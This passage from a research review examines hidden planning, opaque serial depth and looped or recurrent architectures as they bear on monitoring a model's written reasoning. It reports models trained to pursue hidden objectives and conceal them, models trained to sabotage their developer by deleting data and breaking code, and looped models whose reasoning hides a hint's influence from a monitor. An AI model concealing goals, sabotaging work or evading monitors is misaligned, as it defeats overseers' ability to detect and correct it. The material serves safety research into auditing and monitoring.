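The same method exposed reasoning that the model never wrote down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model represented "spider" internally and answered 8. After the researchers swapped this representation for that of "ant", it answered 6. On 50 questions of this kind, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 topped the lens's list in successively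 later layers of one forward pass.

These are chains of steps, and neither they nor the rhymes show that the model scores several complete plans. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers describe its picture of the model's internal reasoning as approximate and incomplete. In a test with 90 questions, they separated the part of an intermediate concept that the lens could read from the part it could not. Swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, but only 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the readable part. The lens therefore seems to capture most of what matters in short factual reasoning, but this may not hold for a long or unfamiliar plan.

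### Where transformers fail to learn search

Some transformers don't learn to search even when trained to. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) studies this using graph connectivity, the problem of finding which points in a network of links can be reached from which others. Small transformers learned to solve it when the training examples were well chosen.

The transformer searches from every point at once, unlike a textbook search that follows one path at a time. For each point, the transformer keeps a set of the points reachable from that point, and each layer expands these sets. The number of points it can cover grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer doubled the distance covered, for instance, six layers would reach 2⁶ = 64 links away.

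However, the transformers had trouble learning the task on larger graphs. Neither adding parameters nor letting them write out their search solved the problem. The authors conclude that making models bigger won't give them robust search abilities.

This is evidence that training may fail to find a search procedure that the architecture could represent. But relying on that failure to keep search out of a model would be risky. The experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on one artificial problem, whereas large language models have far more varied training. A model that fails to learn search on large graphs may still search on smaller problems.

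### Goals that researchers put there on purpose

A hidden goal requires less machinery than search, and ordinary transformers can have one. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues showed this by deliberately training a language model to have a hidden goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers as a person might. Marks and colleagues first taught the language model about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

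The model also exploited errors that it had learned about but was never rewarded for exploiting. This is the best reason to say it had an objective, because separately trained habits would probably not have spread to the new cases. A sceptic could reply that it had learned one broad rule, to do whatever reward models are said to like. The experiment doesn't settle which description is right, but either way a single disposition produced many different behaviours.

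Marks and colleagues then asked four teams, who knew nothing about the objective or the training, to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a similar model and its training data with *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) so that others could test auditing methods on it.

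In 2026, Anthropic held another blind audit, this time of three models it had trained to sabotage the company. The models deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers when Anthropic used them internally, but generally not in other settings. This shows that a transformer can tie harmful behaviour to a particular context. Anthropic did not train the models to hide their sabotage, so they are an easier test for auditors than a model that conceals its aims.

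Such goals can leave readable traces inside a model. In a model trained to score well with biased reward models, the Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". The researchers already knew what these models had learned, so the words were much easier to interpret than they would be in an unexamined model.

All of these models show that a hidden goal can exist in an ordinary transformer, but not how often normal training produces one. In a small example of an unintended mismatch, the Sokoban network's path values omit the penalty for each step, even though the training reward included it. This did little harm because the network usually found short routes anyway.

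### How far ahead the plans reach

| Network | Loops | Farthest planning found | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban DRC (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Yes | 50 steps | It may not evaluate complete plans |
| Sokoban ResNet (Taufeeque and colleagues) | No | 50 steps, less accurately | The 50-step figure comes from a probe alone |
| Leela chess network (Cruz) | No | Seven moves | It may not choose between lines by their value |
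| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | No | The end of a line of verse | It may not compare complete lines |

A 50-step plan in Sokoban may contain only a few real decisions, because most of the steps follow a route the network has already chosen. All the plans in the table also end within one puzzle, one game or one line of verse, so none comes close to a hidden plan that a model pursues over days of work.

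Longer plans might exist and go unnoticed, because the searches relied on researchers knowing in advance what a plan would look like in each of these tasks. When Bush and colleagues moved from Sokoban to a simplified version of Pac-Man, their original probe for the agent's route found little. They had to experiment to find one that worked, and it covered only the next 16 steps. Nobody knows in comparable detail what to look for in a model that manages a company's software.

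We can't tell from the table how much the architecture contributed, because the networks also differ in size, task and training. Leela's network learned from games played with a handwritten search, the Sokoban agents learned from reward alone, and Claude learned mainly from text. Any of these differences could affect how much a network plans.

The Sokoban experiments allow the fairest comparison, because the DRC and the ResNet learned the same game with the same training method. They show that planning did not require loops. The DRC, which has loops and memory, planned better and could use extra time, but it also had different filters and a different number of weights, so the loops may not account for the whole gap. The poor results of the flat-memory network suggest that a memory laid out like the board mattered at least as much as the loops. Banning recurrence would have made these agents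 weaker players without preventing them from planning.

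## Limiting the depth of hidden computation

The Sokoban ResNet could plan without loops because its plans fitted into its layers. A transformer whose reasoning took more consecutive steps than its layers allow would have to write some of it down. A developer could therefore limit the number of layers, or a more exact measure of depth, and expect longer reasoning either to appear in the text or not to happen. Korbak and colleagues expect that AI systems capable of the most severe harms will rely on sophisticated planning, and a depth limit would push this kind of thinking into the text.

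How much a depth limit achieves depends on which kinds of reasoning need many consecutive steps. A network does a lot of work in parallel, and some problems that seem to require a long chain of steps need only a few parallel rounds.

### A forward pass as a shallow circuit

Complexity theorists study this question with circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps. A circuit that adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, still uses seven gates but has a depth of only three. Depth therefore measures how long a computation would take with unlimited parallel processing.

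A longer input makes a transformer's circuit wider but hardly any deeper, because every token passes through the same layers. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) builds on their earlier proof that a transformer that answers without generating intermediate steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the length. Each gate may take any number of inputs, and some gates can compute a majority vote.

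Three kinds of problem probably lie outside this class: tracking a finite-state machine, which changes state with each symbol it reads; deciding whether a chain of one-way links leads from one point in a graph to another; and solving systems of linear equations. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how many written steps a transformer would need to handle such problems.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
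|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Any finite-state machine |
| About n² | Whether a path connects two points in a directed graph |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

The last three rows assume a slightly idealized form of attention and normalization. More importantly, nobody has proved that the three problems lie outside TC⁰. That holds only if TC⁰ is strictly smaller than the classes NC¹, NL and P, as most complexity theorists believe. The results are also asymptotic. They imply that any fixed depth fails once the input is long enough, but a 60-layer model might still handle every input its users give it.

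A circuit that provably fails on some inputs may still succeed on nearly all of them. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on typical inputs. One of the paper's tasks is to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects, with each rearrangement drawn from a set of 60. For long series, the ceiling is 1 in 60, the same as guessing. This result also assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, because otherwise a shallow circuit could solve the task perfectly.

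The ceiling applies to every transformer, however its developers trained it. It also applies when someone replaces the chain of thought with filler tokens, since filler adds width but no depth. In experiments with four-layer transformers, models that wrote out each intermediate result solved series of every length from 8 to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the text. Models trained without written steps succeeded only when the series was short enough for their four layers to handle.

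He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. However, nobody knows how well the models could do on these problems without written reasoning, so the drop may be partly because they had never learned to answer without it.

### What a few more layers add

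Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that depth can grow very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, and still be enough to simulate finite-state machines and to determine whether two points in a graph are connected.

The proof for graphs works by repeated doubling. Let B₀(i, j) be true if a link leads from i to j or if they are the same point. In each round, the network computes

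B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) is true if B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are both true for some point k

After ℓ rounds, B_ℓ covers every path of up to 2^ℓ links. The network checks all possible midpoints k at the same time, so each round takes two layers. For a graph with n points, the construction needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A 32-layer transformer could handle up to 128 points, and an 80-layer one up to about 2.1 billion.

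The second figure is unrealistic because the construction also gives the network n³ blank tokens to work on, which is about two million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion points. The number of tokens an actual 80-layer model can process would limit it long before its number of layers did.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, give a similar result for models that do write. Their transformer writes out a depth-first search, which follows links until it gets stuck and then backs up to try another branch. They prove, with computer-checked proofs, that a transformer with k layers (k ≥ 3) can look

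1 + 2^(k−3)

links ahead before it writes each step. With 13 layers, that is 1,025 links. A reader would see the route the model takes but not the look-ahead behind each choice.

Cutting a model from 60 layers to 30 would reduce this horizon from about 10¹⁷ links to about 134 million, which is still more than almost any task needs. A depth limit that left a language model usable would therefore hardly restrict it on problems of this kind. However, both results show only that suitable weights exist. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can find weights that perform a search, but their proof covers only a two-layer model trained on carefully chosen examples, not the deeper models that look far ahead.

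### Counting gates instead of layers

The number of layers is a poor basis for a limit, because engineers can disagree about what counts as one. They might count normalization as a separate layer, for instance, or treat it as part of the attention layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore measure depth in gates. For a network that computes the function f_θ and has S parameters, they define

Depth(f_θ) = min over circuits C of (length of the longest path in C)

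where C ranges over all circuits that compute f_θ with a number of gates polynomial in S. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The limit on size excludes a giant table of stored answers, which would be shallow but impossibly large.

Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between one point that people can read and the next. Someone has to decide which points count as readable. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens.

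Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on depth from the network as built. Their algorithm starts at each readable output and works backwards. At every operation, it adds that operation's depth to the depth of its deepest input, and stops when it reaches another readable point. A sum of n numbers has depth ⌈log₂ n⌉, because a circuit can add them in pairs.

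They illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (depth 1) and applies ReLU (1), for a total of 2.
2. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four values by weights in parallel (1), adds up the products (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a total of 4.
3. The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds up the products (2), for a total of 3.

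The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise it only to 11, since each of the two sums would need one more level. Adding a third hidden layer of four units instead would raise it to 13.

The same method works for real models. Gemma 3 1B, an open language model from Google with about a billion parameters, has 26 layers. Of these, 22 attend only to the latest 512 tokens and have a depth of 169 each. The other four attend to the whole context of T tokens and have a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ T each. Including the first and last steps, the total depth is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, or 4,490 at the maximum context length.

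| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Bound calculated by hand | Bound from the automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The automatic calculator takes seconds instead of hours, but its results are about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts. For example, it may count the addition of a constant as a separate step when a circuit could include it in a sum already under way. Much of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers, so a depth of 4,490 doesn't mean the model can take 4,490 steps of reasoning. The figure is mainly useful for comparing models.

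The comparison matters most when it is between different kinds of architecture. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D the number of values per token, T the number of tokens and K the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Architecture | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in tokens | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network that carries a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
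| Transformer that reasons in unreadable vectors | K × L(log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit in terms of L, T and D |
| Diffusion model that repeatedly revises readable text | The depth of one revision |

In an ordinary transformer, each sum over a context of 131,072 tokens adds only 17 to the depth, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072. In the recurrent network, the longest path can pass through every token in turn. This difference is far too large to depend on how gates are counted.

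Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran their calculator on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feedforward parts. The model had 91 billion parameters but used only about 11 billion per token, and the calculator gave it a depth of 4,096. For Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number per token, the calculator gave 11,268. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower than dense ones, in which every token uses all the parameters.

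The comparison is imperfect because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and a context of 128,000. Scaled down to 28 layers, Gemma's depth would be about 6,600, so the number of layers accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap. The experts help because they let a developer add parameters side by side instead of in more layers, but a developer could still build a mixture-of-experts model as deep as a dense one.

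### Redwood's version of the measure

The safety organization Redwood Research has proposed a variant called NLS depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of a longest path between readable points but defines "readable" more strictly. Text counts as readable if the model learned what its tokens mean from material people can understand and no later change makes the tokens carry another kind of data. Developers can therefore work out a model's NLS depth before they train it.

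Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful gates. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit values, as long as the circuit has no more than 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, d values per token and a context of S tokens, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Take a model with 60 layers, 4,096 values per token and a context of 131,072 tokens. The logarithms are 12 and 17, so

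60 × (4 × 12 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 82 = 4,920

Doubling the context would add 60 to this and doubling the width would add 240, while doubling the number of layers would add 4,920.

The depth figure for this 60-layer model is close to the bound of 4,490 for the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B, but the two figures come from different measures. Sheffield and colleagues calculated an NLS depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B. In their measure, one gate can multiply two values by fixed weights, add the products and apply ReLU, which takes three gates in the other measure. They also save a level in many sums by packing two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit value.

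Normalization also makes a large difference. Each layer of Gemma 3 1B normalizes its values at four main points, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues count 17 gates for each. Sheffield and colleagues compute most of the same normalization factors in parallel with other work, so these factors add little to the longest path. A depth limit is therefore meaningless unless the assumed gates are specified. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers of models with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculating both the same way.

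### How fast depth has grown

Among open models, NLS depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, so a model would need 16 times as many of these parameters to be twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and developers follow the Chinchilla scaling laws, which recommend increasing training data in proportion to these parameters, depth will double only every three to four years.

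No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have lengthened their models' reasoning mainly by having them write more.

Kimi-K3, one of two models that stand out from the trend, uses a form of attention that updates a hidden state from token to token. The extra depth is moderate because a circuit can do most of this work in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues still find it somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth gained by adding layers.

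The other outlier is DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each of its 61 layers runs two long normalization procedures, and each procedure adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. Each procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't carry out hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard counting this added depth as a flaw in their definition.

They also report, however, that omitting these procedures shortens the longest path by only 25%. That would leave a depth of more than 9,000, whereas the formula gives about 5,000 for a standard 61-layer transformer with the width and context of the example above, so the normalization can't explain the whole anomaly. Enforcing a limit would require examining what the longest path computes as well as its length.

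### Does planning need depth?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a shallow network would struggle to plan within one forward pass, citing a theorem about Markov decision processes, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. In each situation, an agent chooses an action, chance determines the next situation, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that finding the best policy is complete for P. A fast parallel method for this problem would therefore give one for every problem solvable in polynomial time, which most theorists think is impossible.

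The same paper proves that the problem becomes easy to solve in parallel if chance plays no part. The method is again repeated doubling. Let C_r(i, j) be the lowest cost of getting from situation i to situation j in at most 2^r steps. Then

C_{r+1}(i, j) = min over k of [C_r(i, k) + C_r(k, j)]

A plan can be very long without requiring much serial computation. Ten rounds are enough for a plan of 1,024 steps. If there are also 1,024 possible situations, each round needs one level of additions and ten levels of comparisons to find the best midpoint. The total depth is 110, about 2% of the depth of the 60-layer model above, and the computation takes about 20 billion operations.

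Doubling works because the best way to get from i to k doesn't depend on what happens after k, so the network can plan both halves separately and join them. When chance is involved, the agent could be in any of several situations halfway. The best first action depends on the value of every situation that might follow, and those values depend on later choices.

Doubling also needs a table with an entry for every pair of situations. In Sokoban, four boxes and a player on an open 8 by 8 board can be arranged in about 38 million ways, so the table would need more than 10¹⁵ entries. No network could hold that, so a model that planned in Sokoban would need some other method, even though the game involves no chance. Exact doubling is a realistic threat only when there are few situations, as with routes on a small map or steps in a short procedure.

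The theorem about uncertain planning has its own weakness as a safety argument, because it concerns only the best policy in the hardest cases. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove that planning is even harder when the agent sees only part of its situation, as agents in the real world usually do. Then even a model that wrote out its reasoning at length probably couldn't find the best policy efficiently. Agents have to settle for plans that are good enough, and the theorem doesn't establish how much depth those require.

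### What gets past a depth limit

A shallow network can still search, in the narrow sense, by evaluating many plans in parallel. Picking the best of a million plans then adds only 20 to the depth. A depth limit interferes more with search in which each new candidate depends on the result of the last one.

Sheffield and colleagues accept that a model can consider many strategies in parallel, but suggest that it might eventually have to develop one strategy and keep revising it. Their examples of dangerous tasks that seem to need long serial thought include setting up a secret deployment inside an AI company and plotting to disempower humanity. These examples are plausible, since each task involves many obstacles the model couldn't foresee.

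A third example, behaving well in training in order to gain power later, is much weaker. In Carlsmith's toy estimate, the necessary reasoning takes about ten steps, and a model that had stored the conclusion could skip them. Memorized heuristics and stored responses to a cue raise the same problem. If a model has learned during training how people usually break into a certain kind of system, it can recall the next move without working it out.

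### What training finds within the limit

In practice, language models plan far fewer steps ahead in one pass than their depth would allow. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested this with star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length start from a central point. They gave the model the far end of one branch and asked for the first point on the path to it from the center. Each training run used branches of a single length and rewarded only the right answer, so a model couldn't start with easy cases and work up to harder ones.

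A small transformer trained from scratch learned to solve graph problems that required three steps of look-ahead but failed at four, and adding layers didn't help. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, a predecessor of Astra, reached seven, though Xu and colleagues could test it only with examples in the prompt. Language models trained on problems of six or more steps never did better than guessing. Yet some models trained on five-step problems could solve problems of up to eight steps, so the difficulty lay in discovering the method rather than carrying it out.

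Different training data can remove part of this difficulty. Xu and colleagues note that models in earlier experiments learned to do at least 15 steps in one pass by training on a mix of short and long problems. The networks in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* learned a form of the doubling method, while the models that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch seem to trace the path back from its end.

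Some models plan only five or seven steps ahead in one pass because of how developers happened to train them, and a limit on depth would not keep the number that small. A developer could keep the same architecture, train on a better mixture of easy and hard problems, and get a model that plans much further ahead without writing anything. People who rely on reading a model's reasoning would then lose the reassurance that the small number gives them.

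### What a limit can still do, and what it costs

A depth limit forces a model to reason in text when each step depends on the result of the one before, the model can't merge or memorize the steps, and there are more steps than fit into one forward pass. These conditions probably hold for much of a long, unfamiliar project in an unpredictable environment. They don't hold for most of the simpler ways a model could cause harm. Even where the limit forces the model to write out its reasoning, people may not be able to understand what it writes.

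The price of a tighter limit is easiest to see in the experiments of Merrill and Sabharwal (2025). They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on the task of combining rearrangements of five objects and measured the longest series that the best model of each size could follow with at least 95% accuracy. The number of layers d needed for a series of length n closely fitted

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

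By this formula, a model with 24 layers can follow a series of about 310 rearrangements, while one with 12 layers can follow only about 55. Adding width helps much less than adding layers. In models with six layers, each doubling of the width added about seven rearrangements, so going from a width of 512 to 1,024 would raise the limit from 23 to 30.

A shallower model can compensate by writing out more steps, but this is inefficient. The number of layers needed for this task grows only with the logarithm of the length, whereas in theory the number of written steps must grow faster than the logarithm, and He and colleagues' small models solved the task only when they wrote one step for every item. On the star-shaped graphs, models learned to write out the path much more easily than to plan it internally. Those that Xu and colleagues trained to write it out solved 20-step problems after just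 20 weight updates. The main drawbacks of a shallower model for users would be longer and slower answers, and worse performance whenever a task left no time to write.

Holding depth near its present level would burden developers much less than reducing it. Depth in open models has grown so slowly that a limit of twice today's value would leave room for several years of ordinary scaling. That limit would still rule out a model that reasons for 1,000 steps in unreadable vectors, because such a model would be about 1,000 times as deep as a single forward pass.

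## Choosing whether to allow recurrence

Recurrence is the easiest way around a limit on the number of layers, because a network that runs its layers again does more serial computation with the same weights. Recurrent designs differ greatly in how much unreadable computation they permit. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) warns that people easily confuse these designs and wrongly treat them as equivalent.

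### Five ways to send information back

A looped transformer runs a block of layers several times before it writes a token. Its effective depth is

L_eff = L_fixed + R × L_loop

where L_loop is the number of layers in the loop, R the number of passes through it, and L_fixed the number of layers that run only once. Inkling 2 Mini, a small open model from the company Thinking Machines, runs 12 of its 24 layers three times per token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). Each token therefore goes through 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layers. In the standard design, the first pass at the next token can't use what the last pass worked out at this one, except through the written text. The depth between readable points stays at 48 however long the text gets, and for this reason *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*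 says that such loops don't let a model track a changing situation indefinitely.

COCONUT, a method Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces some written reasoning with hidden steps. At each step, the network feeds its last layer's output, a long list of numbers, back into the first layer in place of a token. Each hidden step adds the depth of a full forward pass.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the written token but send the hidden state back along with it. The input for the next step is

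u_t = W_H h_{t−1} ⊙ σ(W_G e_t)

Here h_{t−1} is the last layer's state from the previous step, e_t is the list of numbers representing the token just written, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token controls the strength of each part of it. This operation adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

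Wang, Cai and colleagues' design returns the full hidden state to the first layer alongside the readable token. An unreadable computation can therefore continue across the whole text, which increases opaque serial depth. As they point out, the design doesn't change how total serial depth grows, because writing T tokens takes T passes through the layers either way. Sheffield and colleagues name scaled-up versions of this design as an especially concerning case.

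Recurrent layers keep a state of their own and update it at every token. How much depth they add depends on the form of the update. Suppose it is linear, h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + b_t, where A_t and b_t depend only on the layer's input. Two updates in a row then combine into one of the same form:

h_t = (A_t A_{t−1}) h_{t−2} + (A_t b_{t−1} + b_t)

A circuit can merge linear updates in pairs, as it does when adding numbers, and so process 1,000 tokens in about ten rounds. Non-linear updates generally can't be merged this way, so each one has to be computed after the one before.

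The last design, a looped model that shares one cache between passes, is easy to overlook. Attention reads from a cache that stores results for every earlier token at every layer. A looped model can keep a separate cache for each pass or share one to save memory. The forum post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* raises the possibility that sharing removes the limit on depth. This would happen if the cache held results from the last pass and the first pass at the next token could read them. With 12 layers looped three times, those results would already be 24 layers deeper than the first pass's own results, and each new token could add another 24.

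The table applies these designs to a 24-layer model over 1,000 tokens or hidden steps. The looped versions run 12 of the layers three times.

| Design | Longest chain of layers between readable points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 24 |
| Looped block, separate caches | 48 |
| Looped block, shared cache of last-pass results | About 24,000 |
| COCONUT | About 24,000 |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | About 24,000 |
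| Non-linear recurrent layers | About 1,000 |
| Linear recurrent layers | 24, plus about ten merging rounds in each |

These figures are upper limits, and a trained network may use much less. Wang, Cai and colleagues took four solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens, that a full-bandwidth model had written one token at a time. They then processed each finished text in three parallel passes, which let hidden information travel only two tokens along the feedback path. The most likely next token matched the original run's at 99.88% of positions, so this model evidently made little use of longer hidden chains. But it had only a billion parameters and was trained with only two steps of feedback. Reinforcement learning on long problems might teach a larger model to use such chains far more.

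### Inside the extra passes

Loops also differ in how they treat the prompt. In a carry loop, the prompt enters once, and each later pass sees only the state that the previous pass left behind. A re-read loop starts from random numbers and receives an encoded copy of the prompt, e, on every pass:

carry: h_{k+1} = f(h_k)

re-read: h_{k+1} = f(h_k, e)

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) compared how five small carry models and three small re-read models responded to random noise added to the state at the start of the loop. Noise four times the size of the state made every carry model produce broken or unrelated text, while the re-read models were largely unaffected by noise fifty times the size of the state.

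With weaker noise, twice the size of the state, the carry model Ouro-1.4B still wrote fluently but refused only 25% of the requests in a safety test, compared with 73% without noise. Most of the changed answers were not harmful. Of 73 that the researchers examined, 12 complied with the harmful request and 24 answered a harmless misreading of it.

The test somewhat favors re-read loops, because the noise damages a carry loop's only copy of the prompt but leaves a re-read loop's copy intact. That intact copy is also the practical argument for re-reading, because the prompt includes the developer's instructions, and the loop can read them again on every pass, however far its state has drifted.

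Olszowiec and colleagues also recorded which token each model would have output after each pass. In six of the eight models, 76–89% of answer tokens were final after the first pass. In a seventh, 96% were final by the second pass. Huginn, a re-read model, was the only one whose tokens settled gradually, with 33% final after one pass and 90% final only after 8 to 11 of its 16 passes. The models switched from one token to another about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones.

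This is some evidence that looped models don't silently work through a long argument at every token. But most tokens are easy to predict, and an important hidden computation might affect only a few of the harder ones. A later pass can also prepare information for the tokens that follow without changing the current one. The researchers let every loop run to the end, so they don't know how much worse the text would have been if the models had stopped after one pass.

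Extra passes sometimes made predictions worse. The basic Ouro models, trained with four passes, predicted prompt text best after three or four and did worse after six. Versions tuned for reasoning usually predicted prompt text best after one or two. Huginn's accuracy, by contrast, rose from 45% to 62% over its passes and never fell.

### What developers gain

Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave Inkling 2 Mini the same overall score as Qwen3.8 27B, an ordinary model with about five times as many active parameters. Inkling took 9 minutes and cost $0.59 per task, while Qwen took 38 minutes and cost $3.53. Loops don't explain all of these savings, because Inkling is also a mixture-of-experts model, which reduces computation too.

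Loops help with reasoning more than with knowledge, because a network needs weights to store facts and a loop adds no weights. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a research version of the model whose number of passes can vary. With more passes, this version did better on tasks involving long documents but no better on tests of factual recall.

A loop may also let a network make better use of the facts it has. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) explains that an ordinary transformer's knowledge is tied to particular layers. In the earlier question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model might identify the spider in layer 30 but store the number of legs in layer 10. It couldn't return to layer 10 within the same forward pass, so it would need another copy of that fact in a later layer. A looped model can pass through layer 10 again.

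This is the main reason to expect loops to favour general procedures over collections of special cases. That preference helps accuracy on new problems, but it could help or harm safety because search is also a general procedure. Hubinger and colleagues list shared weights among the things that might make learned search more likely.

Feeding hidden states back into the model can bring similar gains. After tuning to follow instructions, the best full-bandwidth model solved 73.1% of a set of school mathematics problems. An ordinary model trained on the same 400 billion tokens solved 68.4%, and one trained on a trillion tokens solved 70.1%. The feedback increased the cost of training by about half. A developer who avoids recurrence for safety therefore gives up gains that competitors may get by using it.

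### More loops, less writing?

A model that can do more computation before each token needs to write down less of its reasoning. The cleanest way to measure this is to vary only the number of passes in a single model, as Thinking Machines did with the research version of Inkling.

One of their measures was the no-CoT time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to estimate it. A task's length is the average time a person needs to solve it with a calculator, paper and pencil. For some tasks, the researchers had measured times or ran small trials, and for the rest they used a language model's estimates. As a second measure of difficulty, they gave another model, o3-mini, eight attempts at each task and counted the tokens in the shortest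 reasoning that reached the right answer.

The research model's time horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. Its performance on a test of serial reasoning kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as it was trained with. Its written reasoning became shorter with more passes but stayed legible. In tests of whether it would sabotage tasks as an agent, its results did not trend upward with more passes.

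These results are reassuring for a small number of loops in a small model, though the company that sells the model ran the tests. A horizon of 37 seconds allows little hidden plotting, but it is more than double the horizon for one pass.

A looped model can write less reasoning when it uses more loops and still write more than its competitors. Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 152,000 tokens per task, 38% more than Qwen3.8 27B. Before fine-tuning, the full-bandwidth models also often reached answers with less written reasoning when they used the feedback. This effect was weaker after fine-tuning on worked examples, perhaps because ordinary models had written those examples out step by step. Training can evidently keep a model writing out steps that its architecture no longer requires, and different training could presumably stop this.

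Even long written reasoning can leave out the reason for an answer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) gave Ouro models questions with a hint and checked whether their written reasoning revealed the hint's influence. Its stress tests also told the models to conceal that influence. In most tasks, the hint was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess.

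Their score allows for the fact that a model may not need the hint. It is

score = min(F / E, 1), with E = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of correct answers without and with the hint, and F is the share of correct answers with the hint in which a second model, the monitor, sees that the hint was used. Suppose the hint raises accuracy from 40% to 80%. At least half of the correct answers then depend on it, so E = 0.5. If the monitor catches the hint's influence in 30% of them, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

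The researchers ran Ouro-1.4B with four passes, its usual number, and with eight. Under one of the two stress tests, three of the eight tasks showed a clear fall:

| Task | Score with four passes | Score with eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed relatively stable. The drops don't seem to come from shorter reasoning, since average length under this test rose from 3,745 to 4,177 tokens. The model's average accuracy hardly changed. In the examples the researchers read, the model with four passes often worked openly from the user's guess. With more passes, it tended to present the guess as a check on its own reasoning or not mention it.

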